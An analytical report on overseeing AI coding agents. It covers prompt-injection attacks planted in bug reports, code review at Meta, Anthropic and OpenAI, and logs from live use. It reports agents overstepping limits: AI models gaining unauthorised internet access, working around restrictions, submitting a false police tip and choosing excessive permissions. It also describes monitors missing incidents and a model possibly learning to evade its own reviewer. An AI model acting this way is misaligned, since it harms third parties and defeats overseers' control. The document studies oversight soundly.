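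Treating those 4,176 runs as independent would give a confidence interval of about 65% to 68%, which is far too narrow because all the variants came from six original issues in two Python projects. Daniel Vaughan's blog post about the study, *IssueTrojanBench*, reports the same 72.2% success rate for five of the six ways of delivering the request, which suggests the agents handled many of the variants as near-copies. The study shows that these agents readily followed harmful requests in those six issues, but not that two-thirds of malicious issues would work elsewhere.

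The models were also older than those in the Trajectory Labs test. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 carried out 41.1% of the harmful requests, and Codex Desktop with GPT-5.3 Codex carried out 84.8%. Singh and colleagues found that nearly all refusals came from the models, not the surrounding software. This agrees with the Trajectory Labs result for bypass mode, where the newer Claude models resisted attacks without an approver's help.

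What the attacker asked for mattered at least as much as the model. Vaughan's breakdown of the results gives these success rates:

| Harmful action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Installing an untrusted software package | 96.6% |
| Weakening the agent's own settings | 84.7% |
| Leaving a script that runs later | 59.8% |
| Overloading the computer | 24.9% |

Installing a package is a normal part of fixing software, and the user had asked the agent to work on the issue that contained the request. An agent can't recognise such a request as an attack just by checking whether it departs from the user's task. The Trajectory Labs scenarios involved fraud, stolen data and phishing for passwords, which are much harder to mistake for ordinary coding. An agent could be very good at refusing those and still install a package because a stranger asked for it in a bug report.

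Permissions probably explain some of the difference too, but the accounts of the study conflict. In *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026), Daniel Vaughan writes that the tested setups had no operating-system isolation, but in his later post he reports that Codex Desktop's sandbox mode and approval policy were present and stopped none of the attacks. The study is therefore poor evidence about what a well-configured sandbox would do. A sandbox that blocked network access would prevent an agent from downloading a new package.

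A January 2026 review reported an even higher attack success rate, above 85%. Reviews draw on studies with different models, defences and attackers, so this figure is best read as a warning about what determined attackers have achieved and can't be used as the expected rate for a particular product.

Comparisons within each test are more informative than the gap between 0% and 85%. In the Trajectory Labs scenarios, attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against Sol as against the newest Claude models when neither had an approver. Restricting Sol's permissions and adding a reviewer cut the success rate of attacks against it by more than two-thirds. Giving attackers 200 attempts instead of one raised their success rate against Opus 4.6 more than fourfold. These effects come from different tests and can't be multiplied together, but each is large enough that a success rate is misleading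 without the model, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

The most useful test for a developer choosing an agent is the one closest to their own use. The Trajectory Labs scenarios are the better guide for an agent that browses the web with access to private accounts. IssueTrojanBench is closer to the work of an agent that fixes bugs reported by strangers, even though it tested older models and has just six original issues. Running those issues against the newest models in auto mode and Auto-review would show how much of the 66.5% remains.

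## Reviewing finished code before it is merged

A coding agent can make an ordinary mistake, such as getting the leap-year rule wrong, even if it resists every planted instruction. It may also follow instructions in a stranger's bug report and add an untrusted package to the project. Either change usually goes into a pull request before it reaches the main code. Reviewers can then examine the whole change at once, run it, and reject it without interrupting the agent.

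### The checks on a pull request

A large company typically applies several checks, the last two of them after the merge:

| Check | In the leap-year task | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Run the parser on known dates, including 29 February | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | Flags known kinds of flaw, such as a password written into the code | A wrong leap-year rule in otherwise tidy code |
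| Model review | Compares the change with its stated aim and the code around it | Mistakes that the reviewing model shares with the agent |
| Human approval | A colleague decides whether the project should accept the change | Anything a hurried reader skims past |
| Staged release | A small share of users get the new parser first | Faults that appear rarely or much later |
| Reversal | Engineers restore the old parser | Damage already done, such as wrong dates saved in a database |

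Tests are weaker evidence when the agent has influenced them. If the agent writes both a parser and its test, it can put the same misunderstanding into both, and the test will pass. Older tests are better evidence, as long as the agent didn't edit them. Tests execute the agent's code, so they should run in a sandbox too.

Even if the proposed code is flawless, review can't undo harm the agent did while working, such as deleting a colleague's branch or leaking a password. Approval of individual actions, sandboxes and output quarantine are the earlier controls meant to prevent that harm.

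### More code than people can review

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average size of a change merged by a person at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

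Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's launch in February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include files that other software generated. The figure doesn't measure how closely people read the code, but Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI also warned in July 2026 that review can become a bottleneck, after its weekly pull requests had more than doubled since the last quarter of 2025.

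Agents' code in public projects often gets no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by AI, and 15.9% had some human participation. A maintainer may have read a change and merged it without commenting, which the records don't show.

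Much of this neglect seems to depend on the project, not on whether an agent wrote the code. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found human participation in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much people evaluated the code.

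Review coverage has also improved. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's. The study summarised each project before combining them, so a few huge projects couldn't dominate the result. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Leaving test changes unreviewed is risky because a weakened test can let later faults through.

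### How Meta's RADAR decides what to merge

Meta responded to its backlog with RADAR, which reviews changes and can merge the ones it considers low-risk without waiting for a person. An AI agent's change goes through these steps:

1. **Sorting.** RADAR separates people's changes from bots' changes, then sorts the bots' changes by source. Some bots run a fixed program that makes the same kind of edit across many files. Once Meta has approved such a program, its changes can skip the risk score and the model review. Changes written by AI can't.
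2. **Eligibility.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law and anything that requires extra reviewers. Many AI changes come from "runbooks", which are preset prompts for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. A runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reversals and few human rejections. It also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes.
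3. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model ranks changes by how likely they are to cause trouble, mainly production incidents. For trusted runbooks, the safest 50% can continue. For most other AI sources, only the safest 20% can.
4. **Model review.** A language model reads the code and looks for signs of safety, such as a change that affects only comments, and signs of risk, such as a logic error. To approve the change, it needs a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and no signs of risk.
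5. **Final checks.** Ordinary software validates the change.
6. **Delay.** RADAR waits for a set period before merging, and a person can still reject the change during that time.

If a change fails a check, RADAR sends it to a human reviewer. A change can merge after the final delay without anyone having looked at it. Adams and colleagues don't report how often anyone objected.

The limits also vary inside Meta. One organisation set the risk threshold for bots so loosely that the score has almost no effect, and it relies on the model review instead. A runbook's clean record is better evidence about recurring mistakes than about prompt injection, since a runbook that has worked well for 60 days could encounter its first planted instruction the next day.

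The default is stricter for changes written by people, of which only the safest 5% are eligible. If an eligible change passes the checks, its author can merge it immediately and have it reviewed by a human afterwards. RADAR then applies a second, stricter set of criteria to decide whether the change needs that human review.

### What RADAR's safety ratios can show

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. Engineers reverted the changes it merged at one third the rate of other changes, and those it merged caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Adams and colleagues calculate that neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

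RADAR was designed to select low-risk changes, so these ratios don't show that it reviews code better than people do. Suppose routine changes cause 1 incident per 10,000 and all other changes cause 50, whoever reviews them. If Meta gave the routine changes to a program that approved everything, the changes it approved would also have one fiftieth the incident rate of the others.

The risk score alone could account for much of the gap. Adams and colleagues give the example of a threshold that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, even if both groups got the same review. RADAR adds several more filters, so a fiftyfold difference could come entirely from selection. Meta could test this by randomly assigning eligible changes to RADAR or to a person.

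Experts also examined the production incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though the footnote reporting this is slightly garbled. That suggests Meta lost little by skipping human review of these changes. But this is a judgement in hindsight by the company that built the system, and it covers only faults serious enough to count as incidents.

The paper calculates the rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 it didn't merge, though people may have merged some of those later. If none of them were ever merged, the incident rate per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high, or roughly 1/31 of the rate for other changes instead of 1/50. The 1/31 figure assumes that the rate for other changes counts only merged changes, which the paper doesn't make clear.

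Meta also relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let more changes through without harming safety, but they give little evidence for it. They report an approval rate of 60.31% after the threshold change but none from before it, and their safety ratios combine all 535,290 changes instead of comparing the two periods.

The paper's claim that RADAR cut the median time to close a change "by over 330%" can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Perhaps human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, which would make the reduction about 77%, but the paper doesn't give the times. It also reports a 35% reduction in the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review. Both figures compare RADAR's changes with human-reviewed ones, and simple changes would probably close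 sooner under any system.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and the eligibility rules changed during the rollout. Engineers sometimes fix a fault without declaring an incident, or reverse a harmless change as a precaution. They may also blame the wrong change when several are merged around the same time. A security weakness that nobody has exploited yet probably wouldn't appear in either ratio. Meta has standardised tools and extensive automated testing, so a company with poor tests shouldn't expect similar results.

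### Anthropic's automated reviewer

Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to the company's code before they are merged. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced a version for customers in March 2026, describes a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. The reviewer comments on the pull request but leaves approval to a person.

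Before Anthropic introduced this system, 16% of its pull requests got substantive review comments, and afterwards 54% did. The amount of comment depends heavily on size:

| Size of change | Share with findings | Average number of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |

More comments aren't necessarily better, but Anthropic says engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, though the figure probably understates false alarms, because a busy engineer may ignore a bad comment without marking it. It also differs from the false alarm rate defined earlier, which divides by the number of harmless changes rather than the number of findings.

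Anthropic also tested the reviewer on past failures. It estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind previous incidents on claude.ai before they reached production. The reviewer would have missed the rest, but all of these bugs had already got past Anthropic's engineers and existing checks.

A retrospective test like this starts with changes that turned out to be bad, so it can't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms on good ones. Suppose 30 of 10,000 changes caused incidents and the reviewer would have caught 10 of them. If it also flagged 2% of the harmless changes, engineers would have had to deal with about 200 false alarms to keep those 10 bugs from being merged. At 20%, there would have been nearly 2,000 false alarms, and many engineers would have stopped reading the reviewer's comments.

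The test also assumes that someone would have understood the warning and fixed the bug. It includes only bugs that people missed, so it can't show how many bugs the model would miss among those that people normally catch. The result supports adding the AI reviewer to Anthropic's existing process, but not replacing human reviewers with it.

### OpenAI's preference for fewer false alarms

OpenAI has a model review every internal pull request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that it accepts some extra misses in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. The model should make a comment when this value is high:

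P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose fixing a bug now would save 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of being right is worth 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. At a 20% chance, its value is 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the model should not post it.

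A comment that is probably wrong can still be worth raising when the possible harm is severe. If a security flaw would take 100 hours to clean up, a comment with a 5% chance of being right would save more than four hours on average. A reviewer tuned to raise only issues it is confident about may therefore raise too few in login or payment code. OpenAI lets developers use written instructions for each project to adjust how readily its reviewer raises issues.

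Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer catches more serious problems and raises fewer false alarms when it can read the whole repository and run code than when it sees only the changed lines. In the leap-year task, for example, it could find another program that depends on the parser's old behaviour.

The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on people's pull requests. This suggests that many of the comments are useful, but a developer may accept an unnecessary suggestion or plan to fix a real bug later. The figures also don't count bugs the reviewer missed.

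OpenAI tested whether its automated reviewer missed bugs that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex. Many of the comments used in the test came from an earlier version of the reviewer, so the test could be missing bugs that both people and that version tended to overlook.

The code's author and its reviewer may also have the same blind spots. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the same work, Trębacz says that OpenAI's code generator and reviewer are part of one model, and warns that the model could learn to write code its own reviewer doesn't flag. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds useful issues in Codex's code and in people's code. The two rates are fairly similar, but that is weak reassurance, because a flaw the reviewer can't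 recognise wouldn't lower either rate.

She has also seen people start to treat the automated review as proof that code is safe. If that makes them read less carefully, the automated reviewer could catch many bugs and still add less protection than its results suggest. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, which suggests that the benefit has outweighed this effect so far, but they don't publish the numbers.

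### Human and AI reviewers on agents' code

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared human and AI review of pull requests written by coding agents. They started with 3,109 public pull requests that had review comments, then selected the 2,456 on which reviewers had commented but not formally approved or rejected the change. The row for mixed review below combines three of their groups:

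| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| AI reviewers and people | 999 | 63.3% | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The merge rates don't establish Chowdhury and colleagues' conclusion that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people. Maintainers may neither comment on nor merge changes that don't interest them, which would lower the merge rate for the AI-only group regardless of what the AI wrote. A higher merge rate also isn't always better, because a good reviewer should stop bad code.

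They also examined the comments on the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that closed without merging. In 60.2% of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments concerned a problem they counted as critical or important. They take this as evidence that noisy comments contributed to the failures. But they didn't measure the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. They recorded who started each conversation, who wrote the code, and whether a related change to the code followed and stayed in the merged version. The last column shows the share of conversations that ended in such a change straight after the first reviewer's comments:

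| First reviewer | Author of the code | Conversations | Ended in a related change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 116,874 | 47.6% |
| AI | Person | 154,469 | 24.5% |
| Person | Agent | 6,519 | 17.5% |
| AI | Agent | 928 | 30.9% |

The table is misleading where it seems to show AI reviewers doing better than people on agents' code. When a person reviewed an agent's code, about two thirds of the conversations continued past the person's first comments, usually because the agent replied. About half of the rest led to a change. When an AI reviewed an agent's code, nearly all the conversations ended after the AI's first comments, and only about 36% of those led to a change. In 94% of the AI reviews of agents' code, the agent was reviewing its own work.

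Across all code, developers adopted 56.5% of the specific edits that people suggested and 16.6% of those that AI reviewers suggested. This gap mostly reflects reviews of code written by people, since agents wrote the code in fewer than 1% of the conversations that AI reviewers started. Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in another 24.0% the AI reviewer had found a real problem, which the developer fixed in a different way.

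People also raise different issues from AI reviewers. More than 95% of the AI comments proposed improvements or reported defects, while people more often asked why the author had made a change. That question matters for an agent's pull request, because code can work and still do something the project's maintainers don't want. Neither study measured how many faults each kind of reviewer missed, so they don't show whether people or AI reviewers are better at catching dangerous code.

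### The dispute over Amazon's approval rule

The Decoder's March 2026 article *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, based on a Financial Times report, reports that Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. The rule reportedly followed a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, and an internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" partly to AI-assisted changes.

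Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company specifically denied that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon also says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

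Other reports cast some doubt on the denial but don't disprove it. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) cites a Financial Times report that someone deleted the reference to AI from the internal document before the meeting about the outages. She also cites a CNBC report that a senior vice president planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site.

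NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers must get two reviews and document each change. This rule could be consistent with Amazon's denial, because it would apply to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI. Public accounts still conflict over whether Amazon ever adopted the narrower rule for AI-assisted changes. In a separate dispute in February, GeekWire reports, Amazon's cloud division rejected a claim that the company's AI coding tools had caused at least two of the division's outages.

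If Amazon's account of the incident is right, a rule that covered only AI-written code wouldn't have applied, because the AI tool gave advice and the engineer acted on it. A rule for changes to critical systems would be easier to enforce, since a company knows which system a change affects but can't always tell whether its author used AI. But it could put more work on the few people qualified to approve those changes, who would need enough time to read them properly.

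## What records from live use show about oversight

Outsiders can't settle the dispute over Amazon's outages because Amazon holds the incident records. The companies that build coding agents also hold most of the logs of what their agents did, and they decide which figures to publish. Unlike benchmarks, these logs cover real projects with real consequences. But they record only what an agent and its controls did, so someone has to judge afterwards whether an action was dangerous.

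### From log to investigation

An ordinary security log can record that a program started, a file changed or a computer tried to open a network connection. OpenAI points out that investigators must still work out why Codex acted and what the user wanted. Codex can therefore export its own records of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of connectors to other services, and connections the network proxy allowed or refused.

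In the leap-year task, these records would include the developer's request, the output of the tests and the decision on whether the agent could fetch the documentation. Suppose the company's endpoint security software, which watches its computers for suspicious activity, then raises an alert because Codex started a program that read a file of stored passwords. OpenAI's process for its own staff would handle the alert like this:

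1. An AI triage agent reads the Codex records, including the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approvals and any network refusals.
2. It writes an analysis to help people tell expected behaviour from a harmless mistake or something more serious.
3. OpenAI's security team reviews the analysis and decides whether to escalate.

The alert probably has an innocent explanation if the developer's tests need a password to run, but probably not if the request for the password came from a stranger's bug report.

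This process starts with an alert, so it can miss harm that the endpoint software doesn't flag. For example, an agent that deletes a colleague's branch with a valid credential makes a normal connection to a familiar server. The triage agent reads tool results, which can contain text written by strangers, so it needs protection from prompt injection too. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of alerts, the share that its staff escalated or the triage agent's error rates.

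OpenAI also uses the logs to see which tools its employees use and how often the network sandbox blocks a connection or prompts for approval. Trębacz and colleagues add that the company tracks Auto-review's refusals, its delays and how often users override it. Of these, overrides come closest to measuring error, because a user who overrides a refusal probably thinks it was wrong. When Auto-review approves a dangerous action, there is no override to count, and the user may never learn about the action.

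### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic used records from live use to compare manual approval with auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

The first scale measured how severe any harm was. A 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from its database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

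Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic found that the rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. The table below uses invented flagging rates to show why this matters:

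| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate (invented) | 1 per 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 |
| Flagged sessions per 100,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Sessions with such harm per 100,000 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

With these rates, a slightly larger share of all sessions would be harmful in auto mode than in manual mode, even though a smaller share of auto mode's flagged sessions were harmful. This happens whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 divided by 2.4). If it flags both equally often, the harmful share in auto mode is less than half that in manual mode. If it flags manual sessions more often, auto mode's advantage is larger than the published percentages suggest.

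The flagging rates could easily differ because people use the two modes differently. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, each session has more chances to trigger a flag. But it also gets more work done, so 7.2 harmful sessions in auto mode could still mean less harm per action than 6.3 with manual approval. A rate per 100,000 actions would be a fairer comparison.

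Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions either. With 100 in each mode, the percentages would mean about 6 harmful sessions against 2, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 1,000 in each, they would mean 63 against 24, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Using a model as the grader may also have favoured auto mode. Auto mode's classifier mostly fails by treating unauthorised actions as authorised. A similar model grading the session afterwards could make the same mistake about the same actions, which would make the 2.4% too low. Anthropic doesn't name the grading model or say how often human graders agreed with it.

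In manual sessions, the user may have clicked "allow" on the harmful action, and Anthropic doesn't explain whether its grader counted that click as an explicit request. If it did, the 6.3% leaves out some of the harm that approval fatigue causes, and the true gap between the modes is wider.

The comparison is still useful because it comes from people's own projects and agrees with Anthropic's tester study. If the flagging rates were similar, it would be fairly good evidence that sessions in auto mode cause less serious harm than sessions with manual approval as people practise it. Without those rates, it describes only the sessions the pipeline flagged.

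### What customer figures measure

About 10% of Gusto's sessions included a refusal, according to the payroll company's own analysis of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck attributes the figure to the team of Martin Emde, who works on Gusto's AI tools for developers. The analysis counts mistaken refusals as well as correct ones.

Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, says that the classifier rarely stopped him and was right when it did. This suggests that some refusals were useful, but he can only judge those in his own sessions. To estimate how much harm the classifier prevented, Gusto would need to sample refusals from many users and assess what would have happened if each blocked action had run.

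Anthropic describes three refusals from its own internal use in enough detail to attempt this:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control.

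The second case is the clearest example of prevented harm, because Anthropic knows which jobs the deletions would have ended. The harm in the first would have depended on what the report contained and who found it. The third would have caused no damage by itself, but the wider access could have made a later mistake or stolen credential much more harmful. Anthropic chose these examples, so they show that auto mode sometimes prevents serious harm but not how often it does.

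Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but it doesn't say whether it compared these users with other people or with their own earlier output. The figure measures how much code people proposed, not how safe or useful the code was. If reviewers, who are the next control, get no extra time, a 25% rise in pull requests leaves them 20% less time for each one.

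People who adopt auto mode may also have been more productive to begin with. Emde had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December, or about ten a day. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, often runs three or four sessions at once. Engineers like these would probably open more pull requests than their colleagues in any mode, although auto mode may well help. Vorwerck wrote about them for Anthropic's blog, so they aren't a random sample of customers.

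The same people also change modes according to the risk. When Kunsman works on production infrastructure, he leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand. Zhou leaves it when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, because he wants to read each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

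Kunsman's habit could explain part of Anthropic's flagged-session result. Suppose serious harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 routine sessions and 10 of every 1,000 production sessions, in either mode. If everyone used auto mode for routine work and manual approval for production work, manual approval would look ten times as dangerous as auto mode. The severity scale adds to this concern because damage to a production system scores a 7, and an agent can't cause it without access to one.

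### What later searches of the logs found

Magnussen told Vorwerck that it would be "very dangerous" to let employees build their own workflows without telemetry (records of what the agents do), and that having it gives Garner Health much more confidence. But such records help only if someone searches them for the right thing, and Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts in 2026 show that this can take a long time.

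*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that Anthropic began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Within a day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Claude was supposed to have no internet access in these tests, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests had noticed the incidents before the review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed them either.

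That review missed some transcripts. Anthropic said in a September follow-up that it had found them in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

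Finding all four known incidents is a useful but weak check on the search. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, so an unfamiliar kind of failure could be harder to find.

Less severe cases came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions on data and on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around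 a restriction when it can't complete a task. This resembles what Anthropic calls overeagerness in coding agents.

The false police tip is the case with the clearest dates. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about one of them. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

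| What happened | Date of the event | When Anthropic found or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Found in August |
| Earliest of the three incidents in the first review | April 2026 | Found on 24 July |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Reported to the police on 7 October |

Anthropic may have found the record some time before it contacted the police, so the 81 days may be longer than it took to detect the tip. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report, that the October cases came out of a review that began in July.

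All these cases come from Anthropic's own tests and internal use. The company ran the four cybersecurity tests without the safeguards it gives customers, so they provide little evidence of how often Claude Code harms a customer's project. They provide better evidence about how problems are detected. Anthropic had the transcripts from the start, and it acknowledges in its July report that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

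Anthropic has since added that kind of monitoring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Сизов, Anthropic has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents.

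Anthropic checked its monitors against the three incidents from July. The new real-time monitors reliably caught this behaviour, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event missed the most serious incident because it treated the environment as a simulation, based on that reasoning. The model that graded the flagged coding sessions could have a similar weakness if it read the agent's account of its own actions, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it read that account.

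### Four gaps and the data that would fill them

The missing totals would be the easiest gap to fill. Anthropic must already know how many flagged sessions it graded, since it calculated percentages from them. If it published that number, along with the number of sessions and actions in each mode, readers could replace the invented flagging rates with real ones. OpenAI published totals for its snapshot of 10,000 actions but not which of the reviewer's decisions were wrong, so neither company has published everything needed for the calculation.

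Totals wouldn't reveal failures that nobody detected. Auditing a random sample of sessions that the pipeline didn't flag could reveal some, but serious harm is probably so rare that the sample would have to be very large. By the rule of 3 divided by *n*, auditors would have to read about 43,000 sessions and find no serious harm to rule out a rate above 7 per 100,000. They could use their time better by sampling more heavily from sessions with access to production systems or credentials. They would still need permission to read people's code, and companies with the most sensitive projects have good reason to refuse.

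Seeded test cases need far fewer sessions. The company would create sessions with known harmful actions in an isolated environment, mix their records in with real ones and count how many the pipeline flags. If it flagged 80 of 100, then for every 10 harmful sessions it found in live use, there would probably be 12 or 13 in total. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the seeded cases resemble real failures. Seeding both manual and auto mode sessions would also show whether the pipeline detects harm better in one mode than the other.

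Random assignment could correct for users choosing their own mode, which no amount of searching can do. Anthropic could have set the default at random for new users, let them change it, and compared everyone by the default they started with. Kunsman's production sessions would then count towards the group he was assigned to, even if he switched modes for them.

If serious harm occurred in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions, as in the invented example, the trial would need about 750,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. It would need more if a few users accounted for many of the sessions. That many sessions would be a lot for one customer, but probably not for a company with as many users as Anthropic.

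Repeating the May and June comparison now wouldn't help much, because the self-selection is now among users of manual approval. Auto mode was optional then, so its users had chosen it. Now that it is the default, many people still use manual approval because they or their employer preferred it, and they may be unusually careful or do unusually sensitive work.

Severity is the hardest missing information to get from an agent's logs, because the consequences often happen elsewhere. Claude's transcript could show that it had submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police through a web form, but only the website's records showed that the tip had ended up as spam. The transcript might have looked identical if the tip had reached a detective. To measure severity, a company would have to ask the people affected whether they recovered their data, how long the repair took and what it cost.

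Rereading the same records can also change judgements about severity and cause. In July, Anthropic described its cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards continuing the task. It also said it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed.

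Outside access to the logs would make such judgements less dependent on the company whose product is under review. METR, for example, has an agreement with Anthropic for its investigation of four cybersecurity incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. To judge ordinary coding sessions, which METR is not investigating, outside graders would need a random sample from each mode, including sessions that the pipeline didn't flag. Any sign of the mode would have to be removed before they scored the harm.
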